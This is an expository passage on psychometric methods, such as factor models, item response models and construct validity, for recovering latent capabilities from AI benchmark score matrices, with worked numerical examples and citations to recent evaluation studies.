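# Recovering latent capability constructs from unlabelled AI evaluation scores

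## What evaluation scores record and which labels are missing

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and records how well it did. Developers, researchers and regulators treat the results as evidence of more abstract properties, such as reasoning ability or honesty, which nobody can observe directly. A family of statistical methods infers these hidden properties from patterns across many scores. Psychologists and sociologists devised most of these methods to study people. If the systems that do well on one mathematics test also do well on nine others, a single ability may explain all ten results, and the methods estimate how much of it each system has. AI evaluation data usually lack reliable labels for which property each score reflects, and sometimes lack any record of which answers were right.

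### The score matrix

The starting point is a table, the score matrix, with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark (a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them). The columns can also be single test items. Here is an invented example, in percentages:

| AI model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
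| D | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| E | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

Suppose that the makers of Candour meant it to test honesty.

Stanford University's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists dozens of real score matrices, from 14 systems by 812 web-navigation tasks to 48 systems by 12,257 exam questions. A cell may hold a pass or fail, a fraction, or nothing, and the blanks are rarely random. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, older models took only the earlier problems, so a blank suggests that the model is old and probably weaker. Evaluators also choose what counts as a row. For tasks such as fixing software or browsing the web, a row is usually an AI model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and handles its errors, so the score partly reflects the scaffold.

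### Two senses of "unlabelled"

Somebody has already graded the answers in the table above, but the table has no construct labels. A construct label is a statement, made before the analysis, of which property a column measures. The column headings are only names and don't state this. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used no construct labels when it applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many scores, to a large leaderboard. It named each quantity afterwards, based on the tasks that depended on it most. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead began by sorting 56 benchmarks under eleven concepts, such as reasoning and bias, and then checked whether the scores of 53 AI models fitted the sorting.

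"Unlabelled" can also mean that the answer key is missing. Before the Algebra column is graded, an analyst might see only that the five models answered one question with 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9. The analyst may suspect that 12 is right, but only because three models agree on it. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliable each of nine small language models was from their answers alone.

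The same gap arises when one AI model judges another's work. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus matched the computed truth on 99.4% of 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials when it had the answer key. Two smaller judges without the key could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The loss of accuracy varies with the judge and the task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a drop of 5 to 18 percentage points on another benchmark.

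A dataset can lack construct labels, an answer key, or both. Without construct labels, the analyst has to infer a property of the AI models, such as how able each one is, and work out which columns reflect it. If the answer key is missing, the analyst first has to infer the correct answer to each item.

### Constructs and common causes

A construct is a property, such as mathematical reasoning, that researchers infer because they cannot measure it directly. A latent variable is the unobserved quantity that stands for the construct in a statistical model. The two are easily confused, and much of the argument in this field is about whether a given latent variable matches the construct it is named after.

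Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two columns rise and fall together across the rows. In the invented table, Algebra and Geometry correlate at 0.86, while Geometry and History correlate at 0.00. The usual explanation for the high correlation is that some AI models have more mathematical ability, which raises both scores.

Correlations between real tests also contain noise. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) separates errors specific to an item, such as confusing wording, from errors specific to the occasion, such as a tired test-taker. Classical test theory writes an observed score as a true score plus error, $X = T + E$. Random error makes the observed correlation weaker than the correlation between the true scores.

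The English psychologist Charles Spearman saw both points more than a century ago. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, corrected for error with the formula

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{pq}}{\sqrt{r_{pp}\,r_{qq}}}$$

where $r_{pq}$ is the average correlation between measurements of one thing and measurements of another, and $r_{pp}$ and $r_{qq}$ are the correlations among repeated measurements of each thing. He checked the method by target shooting. A man fired at a series of numbered bands, then fired at the same series again, and a woman did likewise. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52. But his two rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36, and the formula turned 0.52 into 1.00. The two had been aiming at the same bands, as Spearman knew.

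He then applied the formula to schoolchildren. After correction, whatever was common to their gradings for intelligence correlated at about 1 with whatever was common to their scores on sensory tests, such as telling musical pitches apart. He inferred that one fundamental function, "or group of Functions", lay behind both. That qualification is sensible, because correlations cannot separate one cause from several that always act together. The correction is also noisy. For one school, his two ways of calculating gave 1.04 and 0.96, and he took the mean, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

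Correlations can also have explanations other than a common cause. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) describe a network view, in which skills directly strengthen one another (better reading helps with word problems, for example) and "ability" is just a summary of the network. They mostly adopt the common-cause view but grant that data are often not enough to distinguish the two. They also report a stricter standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, which high correlations alone fall well short of meeting. Under this standard, a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores.

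### Conditional independence

The common-cause idea becomes usable once it takes an exact form. Conditional independence is the assumption that scores are unrelated among AI models with the same value of the latent variable. For $M$ items with results $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ and a latent variable $\theta$,

$$P(Y_1, \dots, Y_M \mid \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{M} P(Y_j \mid \theta).$$

Suppose half of a group of AI models are strong and pass each of two items with probability 0.9, while the other half are weak and pass each with probability 0.3. Each item then has an overall pass rate of 0.6. Of all the models, 45% pass both items (the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 36% if the items were unrelated. This correlation comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of model, because within each half, passing one item makes passing the other no more likely.

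The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld built his latent structure analysis on this assumption around 1950. His data were survey answers, often yes or no, and his hidden variable could be either a set of distinct groups or a continuous scale.

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene used the same assumption for a missing answer key. Their latent variable is the true state $z$ of each case, and several observers report on it with error:

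$$P(a_1, \dots, a_E \mid z) = \prod_{e=1}^{E} P(a_e \mid z).$$

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the version for AI judges. The method estimates how common each true state is. It also estimates a confusion matrix for each judge, which is a table of how often that judge gives each verdict in each true state.

The conditional independence assumption could fail for AI models. Two models that learned the same false claim from the same web page will agree on it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the claim is true. The way an analyst sets up the data can also break the assumption. Rozza and colleagues point out that if the list of candidate answers includes only answers the models gave, and two models produced the list A and B, the models must have disagreed. The researchers therefore present conditional independence as an assumption of a simplified model rather than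 a fact about their data.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

A latent variable that fits the scores well might still be the wrong one. Psychologists took up this problem in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what a test's makers should show before publishing it. The committee introduced the term construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl distinguished it from the familiar procedure of correlating test scores with an independent measure of the outcome of interest.

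Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct correlate. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests across 19 AI models. AgentHarm scores how far an AI agent carries out harmful tasks, and the other test measures whether models comply with forbidden requests under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat their safeguards. After an adjustment for general knowledge, the rank correlation between the tests was 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The authors interpret this as evidence that both tests pick up compliance with harmful requests, but not as evidence about safety in general.

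Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs correlate less than measures of the same one. Here Desai and colleagues found a failure. Benchmarks of reasoning ranked AI models about as similarly to benchmarks of knowledge as to each other, so the scores gave little ground for treating reasoning and knowledge as two things. (The terms "convergent" and "discriminant" come from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, though Kearns credits the idea to Cronbach and Meehl.)

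Criterion validity is the correlation between a test score and an outcome outside the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into concurrent validity, where the outcome is available at the same time as the score, and predictive validity, where the score has to forecast performance in real use. Wang and colleagues found that a composite of two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks across 20 AI models. This is modest evidence of concurrent validity, and the simulated tasks only approximate real retail work.

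Many benchmarks are introduced without evidence of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Just over half offered any such evidence, and about a third compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

### Why a benchmark's name is not evidence

In the invented table, Candour correlates at 0.95 with Algebra, 0.82 with Geometry and 0.47 with History. Its scores are therefore more closely related to the mathematics scores than to the History scores, whatever its makers intended it to measure.

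BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One of its items mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reads carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with bias tests (interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias.

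Benchmarks with different names can also be near-duplicates. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the exam-style MMLU-Pro. Conversely, *BenchBrowser* (2026) notes that two benchmarks described as testing "puzzle-solving" may use quite different families of puzzle. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) found that metrics with the same label, such as "safety score", used different judges and different ways of adding up results.

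Benchmarks can correlate partly because they share a scoring format. In one analysis by Desai and colleagues, a shared format predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated about twice as well as a shared concept did. A benchmark's name is still a reasonable hypothesis about what it measures, though the scores can be evidence against it. In the same study, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, was much closer to other tests of over-refusal than to any capability.

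### Why AI models are not a population like people

Psychologists who correlate test scores usually have many test-takers, mostly unrelated, from a population they can describe. Collections of AI models are smaller, include many related models, and don't come from a population that researchers can describe.

Tables of evaluation scores are often small. Wang and colleagues first saw what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven AI models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so the five rows of the invented table could not prove a relationship between benchmarks even if the scores were real.

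Public leaderboards are larger, with 4,416 AI models in one collection that Truong and Koyejo use, but many of the models are related because developers routinely train existing models further. Kearns describes a study that started with 3,862 leaderboard entries and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 170 families among 285 models, which overstates the variety because it treats a further-trained model as a different family from its parent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses PhyloLM for comparison, a method that reconstructs models' lineage from their outputs alone. One partial remedy, which Desai and colleagues use, is to resample whole families instead of single models when estimating uncertainty.

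Developers may also release only the models that did well in internal tests, as Kearns notes, and this selection can make unrelated scores correlate. If a company releases a model only when the sum of its algebra and history scores passes a threshold, a released model that is weak in algebra must be strong in history. The two scores will then look negatively correlated among released models, even if they are unrelated among all the models the company trained.

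Researchers disagree about how many of psychologists' methods still apply given this. Truong and Koyejo think the mathematics does, but concede that the "population" is whatever researchers choose to evaluate. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of 17 models, rejects factor analysis for them because the method's assumptions do not hold. The objection is strongest against tests whose settings come from human data. When *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) examined a language model's answers to a personality questionnaire, open-mindedness explained only about 6% of the variation in an item meant to measure it. A matrix made entirely of AI scores avoids that problem, but findings from it may not generalise to models outside it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their comparisons between benchmarks as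 descriptions of a fixed set of 18 models, not of AI models in general.

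## Factor models and item response models for continuous capabilities

A factor model formalizes the common-cause idea by representing each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus an error specific to that benchmark. An item response model similarly uses hidden quantities to predict whether an AI model passes or fails a single question. Both treat a capability as continuous, so an AI model can have any amount of it.

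### The linear factor model

Analysts usually begin by standardising every benchmark, which means rescaling its scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. For one AI model with scores on $p$ benchmarks, the linear factor model with $k$ factors is

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is the list of the AI model's $p$ standardised scores, and $f$ is the list of its $k$ factor scores, meaning its positions on the hidden factors. $L$ is a table of loadings with $p$ rows and $k$ columns. A loading of 0.8 means that an AI model one unit higher on the factor should score 0.8 standard deviations higher on the benchmark, if its other factor scores stay the same. $e$ holds one error per benchmark, which includes luck and any lasting feature of the benchmark that no factor explains, such as an unusual output format.

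The model assumes that each factor has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the errors are unrelated to the factors and to one another. This is conditional independence again, in a form suited to continuous scores. It follows that the correlations among the benchmarks must be

$$\Sigma = L\Phi L' + \Psi.$$

$\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix that the model predicts, $L'$ is the transpose of $L$, and $\Phi$ holds the correlations among the factors. $\Psi$ has the error variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so any correlation between two different benchmarks has to come from $L\Phi L'$.

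The diagonal of $L\Phi L'$ gives each benchmark's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain. The rest is its uniqueness. If the factors are uncorrelated, the communality is the sum of the squared loadings, so a benchmark with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 has a communality of 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 and a uniqueness of 0.39. High uniqueness may reflect noise or a real skill that no other benchmark tests, and a single column of scores isn't enough to tell which.

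Fitting the model means choosing $L$, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ to bring $\Sigma$ close to the observed correlations. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used principal axis factoring, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the two. Another common choice is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable.

### Three benchmarks worked by hand

Suppose that benchmarks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, benchmarks 1 and 3 at 0.63, and benchmarks 2 and 3 at 0.56. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings:

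$$\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 0.72, \qquad \lambda_1\lambda_3 = 0.63, \qquad \lambda_2\lambda_3 = 0.56.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only $\lambda_1$:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81.$$

So $\lambda_1$ is 0.9, which makes $\lambda_2$ 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and $\lambda_3$ 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. The communalities are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, and the uniquenesses 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51. (Three negative loadings would fit equally well, which is the simplest of several ambiguities in factor models.)

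The perfect fit is no evidence for a single factor, because the model had three loadings with which to match only three correlations. A fourth benchmark makes a test possible, because it adds three correlations but only one loading. If its loading were 0.6, it would have to correlate at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with benchmarks 1, 2 and 3. If it instead correlated at 0.54 with benchmark 1 and 0.70 with benchmark 3, the first correlation would imply a loading of 0.6 and the second a loading of 1.0, so one factor could not explain both.

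### Principal components are not factors

Principal component analysis also reduces many columns to a few, and studies of AI models often use it for the same purpose. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across AI models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. According to Kearns, if the method is read as a model of common causes, it is a factor model with the error term $e$ set to zero.

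In the worked example, the first component of the three benchmarks has loadings of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, compared with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the factor. The products of the component loadings are 0.79, 0.75 and 0.73, well above the correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The component also accounts for 76% of the variance, while the factor accounts for 65%. The component looks stronger because it is calculated directly from the three columns of scores and includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Percentages of "variance explained" from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

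*From Benchmarks to Skills* prefers factors for this reason and warns that one idiosyncratic, high-variance benchmark can dominate a component. Components are a reasonable way to compress a table of scores, but factors are better for claims about what several benchmarks have in common. The difference between the methods matters most when benchmarks are few or noisy.

### Exploratory, confirmatory, second-order and bifactor models

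In exploratory factor analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor, and the analyst interprets the factors afterwards. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which loadings must be zero. With three mathematics benchmarks and three history benchmarks, for example, the analyst might allow the first three to load only on factor 1 and the last three only on factor 2:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 \\ \lambda_3 & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda_4 \\ 0 & \lambda_5 \\ 0 & \lambda_6 \end{pmatrix}$$

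These zeros specify which capabilities each benchmark does not measure, so a confirmatory analysis still relies on construct labels. Its advantage is that those labels can be tested against the data. If a history benchmark is assumed not to depend on mathematical ability but does, the predicted correlations will differ from the observed ones.

The mathematics and history factors may themselves correlate, and $\Phi$ then records by how much. A second-order model explains that correlation by a general factor $g$ behind both:

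$$f_k = \gamma_k g + \delta_k,$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the loading of factor $k$ on $g$ and $\delta_k$ is the part of factor $k$ that $g$ does not explain. If mathematics has $\gamma = 0.8$ and history 0.7, the two factors must correlate at 0.56. This is the one-factor model again, one level up, and it has the same limitation. With three first-order factors, a second-order model fits exactly as well as one that simply lets the factors correlate. An analyst needs at least four before the data can count against the general factor.

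A bifactor model instead connects the general factor directly to every benchmark:

$$x_j = \lambda_{jg}\, g + \lambda_{js}\, s_k + e_j.$$

Each benchmark $j$ loads on the general factor $g$ and on one group factor $s_k$, such as mathematics. The group factor is uncorrelated with $g$, so it represents what the mathematics benchmarks share beyond general ability. An AI model with a high score on the mathematics factor is better at mathematics than its general ability would suggest, but it may still not be good at mathematics.

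The second-order model is a restricted bifactor model, as *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment in Chinese compulsory education* points out. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 on the mathematics factor, and that factor loads 0.8 on $g$. The group part $\delta$ then has a standard deviation of 0.6, the square root of 1 − 0.64. The first benchmark's loadings are 0.72 on $g$ and 0.54 on the group part, and the second's are 0.40 and 0.30. Both pairs have a ratio of 4 to 3, and the second-order model requires the same ratio for every benchmark in the group. A bifactor model would also allow loadings of 0.72 and 0.54 for one benchmark and 0.40 and 0.60 for the other.

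### Choosing the number of factors

In an exploratory analysis, the analyst must choose how many factors to keep. The oldest rules use eigenvalues, which here are the variances of the successive principal components. Kaiser's rule keeps one factor for each eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should capture at least as much variance as one standardised benchmark. In the three-benchmark example, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27, so the rule correctly keeps one factor.

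On larger tables, Kaiser's rule can keep many factors that reflect only noise, because chance correlations also produce large eigenvalues. Random-matrix theory predicts that a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns will have about 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest above 3. *From Benchmarks to Skills* analysed a table of this size, using Kaiser's rule and also requiring the factors to reach 85% of the variance. The variance requirement doesn't guard against noise, because it can only increase the number of factors kept.

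Horn's parallel analysis accounts for chance by simulating many random tables of the same size and keeping a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the one of the same rank in the random tables. It is usually a better guide than rules that don't account for chance, but the result can depend on which version the analyst uses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports three factors from a version matched to its factor method and two from a version based on principal components. Parallel analysis also simulates rows that are independent of one another, so on a leaderboard with many related AI models, the simulated eigenvalues will be too small and the analyst may keep too many factors.

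A different approach is to fit models with one, two, three or more factors and compare how well they reproduce the correlations. The basic measure is $\chi^2$, which grows both with the mismatch and with the number of AI models, $N$. The degrees of freedom, $df$, are the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the analyst was free to adjust to match them. Two popular indices are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

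$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}}, \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}.$$

The subscript 0 refers to a baseline model in which no benchmarks correlate. If $\chi^2$ is smaller than $df$, the RMSEA is 0 and the CFI is 1.

One of Kearns's models uses five factors to describe the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 BBH subtasks. The 19 subtasks have 171 pairwise correlations. The model has 95 loadings, but ten are redundant because rotating the factors doesn't change the fit, so $df$ is 171 − 85 = 86. With a $\chi^2$ of 1,547, the RMSEA is 0.062. A $\chi^2$ test would overwhelmingly reject this model even though its predictions are close, because in a sample this large even slight mismatches are statistically significant.

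Kearns gives the usual thresholds for CFI as at least 0.90 for acceptable fit and 0.95 for excellent fit. For RMSEA, the corresponding limits are at most 0.10 and 0.06. Kearns applies the same limits to the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), which summarises the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations. These thresholds are conventions, and sources differ on them. *An Investigation of the Factor Structure of the Self-Compassion Scale* cites one source that calls an RMSEA between 0.08 and 0.10 mediocre and another that puts the limit for a good fit at 0.07. CFI also depends heavily on its baseline, a model with no correlations. When nearly all benchmarks correlate strongly, this baseline fits very poorly, so even a crude factor model can get a high CFI.

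Adding factors always improves the raw fit, so information criteria charge for each extra parameter. For a model with $d$ parameters and maximised likelihood $\hat\ell$,

$$\text{AIC} = 2d - 2\ln\hat\ell, \qquad \text{BIC} = d\ln N - 2\ln\hat\ell,$$

and lower is better. With 4,395 AI models, BIC charges about 8.4 per parameter and AIC only 2, so BIC tends to favour fewer factors. Both criteria only rank the candidates, and the best of several poor models still comes first.

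Information criteria and fit indices can also disagree. When Kearns let the size of each AI model influence the five factors, AIC improved from 222,038 to 218,743, but RMSEA worsened from 0.062 to 0.068. Including size probably lowered AIC because it helps predict an AI model's scores. But the expanded factor model also had to reproduce 19 more correlations, between size and each subtask, with only five new coefficients, and its errors on these correlations probably raised RMSEA.

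A model may also fit well only because it is flexible. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six structures to repeated samples of questions from a six-benchmark leaderboard in *AI Cartography*. They compared each structure's RMSEA with how well it predicted held-out responses, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

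| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out responses |
|---|---|---|
| One uncorrelated factor per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure with the best RMSEA predicted much worse than the ordinary bifactor model. Predictive accuracy is also an imperfect test, because the structure with the worst RMSEA, which ignores every relationship between benchmarks, predicted as well as any. This is presumably because an AI model's other answers on the same benchmark are already enough to predict well. Hardy and colleagues therefore also shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark and refitted each structure, to see how much of its advantage depended on the real grouping.

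An overall fit index also doesn't show where a factor model fits poorly. A model with an RMSEA of 0.05 may still leave a few pairs of questions strongly correlated after accounting for the factors. Hardy and colleagues looked for such pairs using modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the model allowed a pair's errors to correlate.

### The two-parameter logistic model

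Benchmark questions usually yield a pass or a fail, and item response models work with these results directly. The most common version for AI evaluation is the two-parameter logistic model:

$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

The AI model's ability is $\theta$. The item's difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which the chance of passing is one half, and its discrimination $a_j$ controls how steeply the chance rises around that point.

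If an item has difficulty 0.2 and discrimination 1.5, the exponent for an AI model with ability 1.0 is −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2, and the probability of a pass is 1 / (1 + 0.301) = 0.77. An AI model with ability −1.0 would pass with probability 0.14. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.35, and the item would be much less useful for telling the AI models apart.

The Rasch model, a common variant of this model, gives all items the same discrimination. Truong and Koyejo prove that under the Rasch model the number of passes contains all the information about ability, which is the best justification for ranking AI models by plain accuracy. When discriminations differ, each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination $a_j$, so a pass on an item with discrimination 2 counts four times as much as a pass on an item with discrimination 0.5. Fonseca Rivera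 and colleagues rejected the Rasch model for their data because discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark.

The three-parameter model adds a floor $c_j$ for guessing, so the probability becomes $c_j + (1 - c_j)$ times the logistic expression. For a four-option question with a floor of 0.25, the 0.77 above would become 0.83.

An item may also draw on several abilities. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, give the multidimensional form as

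$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_j + a_{j1}\theta_1 + \dots + a_{jK}\theta_K)}},$$

where $d_j$ is an intercept, equal to $-a_jb_j$ when there is only one ability. Since the terms add up, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This may be wrong for a question that needs two skills at once, such as reading a long problem and then solving it.

The bifactor version keeps only two terms per item, one for a general ability and one for the item's group:

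$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta_g, \theta_s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_j + a_{jg}\theta_g + a_{js}\theta_s)}}.$$

An AI model with a general ability of 1.0 and a mathematics-specific ability of −0.5 attempts an algebra item with $d_j = -0.5$, $a_{jg} = 1.2$ and $a_{js} = 0.8$. The sum is −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, which gives a 0.57 probability of a correct answer.

Item response models and factor models are closely related. Chen and colleagues show that a linear factor model can describe a hidden continuous response to each item, with a pass recorded whenever the response exceeds a threshold. This gives the logistic item response model if the errors are logistic, and an almost identical model if they are normal. Discriminations can also be converted into loadings this way. If ability has variance 1, a discrimination of 1.5 corresponds to a loading of $1.5/\sqrt{1.5^2 + \pi^2/3}$, or 0.64, and a discrimination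 of 0.5 to a loading of 0.27.

### Why bounded scores call for a logistic link

A linear model can predict scores above 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a mean of 70%, a standard deviation of 15 points and a loading of 0.9. The linear model predicts a score of 110.5% for an AI model three units above average on the factor. The logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1, so its predictions stay within that range.

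The linear model does even worse with single pass/fail items, because differences in difficulty distort the correlations. Suppose 90% of AI models pass an easy item, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. One ability fully explains this pattern, yet the ordinary correlation between the items is only 0.11. A linear factor analysis of many such items may therefore separate the easy items from the hard ones, and analysts could mistake the two groups for two capabilities. They can avoid this with an item response model, or with tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the hidden continuous responses behind the pass/fail scores correlate.

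For whole-benchmark scores, Kearns transforms the data before fitting a linear factor model. Apart from constants, the transformation of a score $B$ with guessing floor $c$ is

$$\ln\frac{B - c}{1 - B}.$$

With no guessing floor, a rise from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41 on the logit scale and a rise from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, so gains near the ceiling count for more. The formula is undefined for a perfect score or a score at or below the guessing floor, so the analyst has to adjust those scores by hand. It also assumes that all questions in a benchmark are equally difficult. If they are not, the benchmark's average score rises more gradually than a single logistic curve with the same discrimination.

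### Estimation by marginal maximum likelihood

Fitting an item response model means estimating the items' difficulties and discriminations while the AI models' abilities are also unknown. The obvious method, joint maximum likelihood, estimates everything at once, so each additional AI model brings another ability to estimate from the same fixed number of items. Errors in those abilities carry over into the item parameters, and Chen and colleagues note that the item estimates then fail to converge on the true values, however many AI models the analyst adds.

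Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by treating abilities as draws from a population, usually a normal distribution with density $\phi(\theta)$, and averaging over it. With $y_{ij}$ equal to 1 if AI model $i$ passes item $j$ and 0 if it fails, the quantity to maximise is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \int \prod_{j} P_j(\theta)^{y_{ij}}\,[1 - P_j(\theta)]^{1 - y_{ij}}\,\phi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the probability of passing item $j$ at ability $\theta$. The inner product runs only over the items that AI model $i$ took, so the method copes with blank cells as long as the AI models' item sets overlap enough.

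The standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from a guess at the item parameters and repeats two steps until the estimates settle. The first step uses each AI model's passes and failures to calculate how probable each value on a grid of abilities is for that model. The second step improves the item parameters, using those probabilities as weights. In the Rasch model, as Truong and Koyejo show, this second step adjusts each item's difficulty until the expected number of passes on that item equals the observed number.

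EM is computationally demanding because of its grid. Truong and Koyejo use 21 grid points for one ability. Six abilities with 21 points each would need a grid of about 86 million points, so software that estimates several abilities often uses random samples instead.

Standard software can fail on large benchmarks even when it estimates only one ability. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ran a widely used EM program on six benchmarks with 2,211 AI models, and it failed to converge on the four with the most items. Their alternative breaks the problem into a series of matrix factorisations and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest competing method. It estimates the abilities together with the item parameters, so in principle it has the weakness of joint estimation, but this matters less here than it would for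 a short exam. Chen and colleagues show that the joint and marginal likelihoods converge as the numbers of AI models and items both grow, and Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small in practice above about 100 items.

Marginal estimation treats the AI models as independent draws from one population, but related models are not independent.

### Scoring a new AI model

Once an analyst has fitted a factor model, a new AI model needs only a factor score. The regression method, which *From Benchmarks to Skills* uses, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores with the smallest expected squared error:

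$$\hat f = \Phi L' \Sigma^{-1} x.$$

The analyst standardises the new scores with the means and standard deviations of the original table, since the loadings refer to that scale.

In the three-benchmark example, the weights are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.17. The first benchmark has the largest weight because it has the highest loading and the least error. A new AI model with standardised scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 has a factor score of 0.59 + 0.14 − 0.09, or about 0.65. The standard error is 0.35, which is large compared with the differences between neighbouring AI models on many leaderboards. Adding more benchmarks with high loadings would reduce the standard error.

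To score a new AI model with an item response model, the analyst holds the item parameters fixed and finds the ability that best explains the new passes and failures. The AI model need not take every item. Under the two-parameter model, the information that item $j$ gives about ability is $a_j^2P_j(1 - P_j)$, which is largest when a pass and a failure are equally likely. With a standard normal prior on ability, 20 items with discrimination 1.5 give a standard error of about 0.29 if the AI model has an even chance of passing each, but about 0.56 if it passes each with probability 0.95.

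The prior matters most for an AI model that passes every item. The likelihood of its responses keeps rising with ability, so without a prior the best estimate is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a standard normal prior and take the most probable ability given the responses, which is always finite. But this estimate depends on the length of the test. An AI model that passes all of five items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5 gets an ability of 1.14, and one that passes all of 50 such items gets 2.30. The responses don't set an upper limit on ability in either case, and only harder items could supply one.

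## Latent class models for discrete states

Factor models and item response models place every AI model on a continuous scale, but some hidden properties are discrete. For example, an answer is right or wrong, and an AI model either complies with a dangerous request or doesn't. A latent class model represents such a property with a few unobserved groups, called classes, each with its own response probabilities.

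### The model as a mixture

Suppose a population contains $C$ classes. Class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of it, and members of that class pass item $j$ with probability $p_{jc}$. The probability of a complete set of results on $M$ items is then

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_M) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{M} p_{jc}^{\,y_j}(1 - p_{jc})^{1 - y_j}.$$

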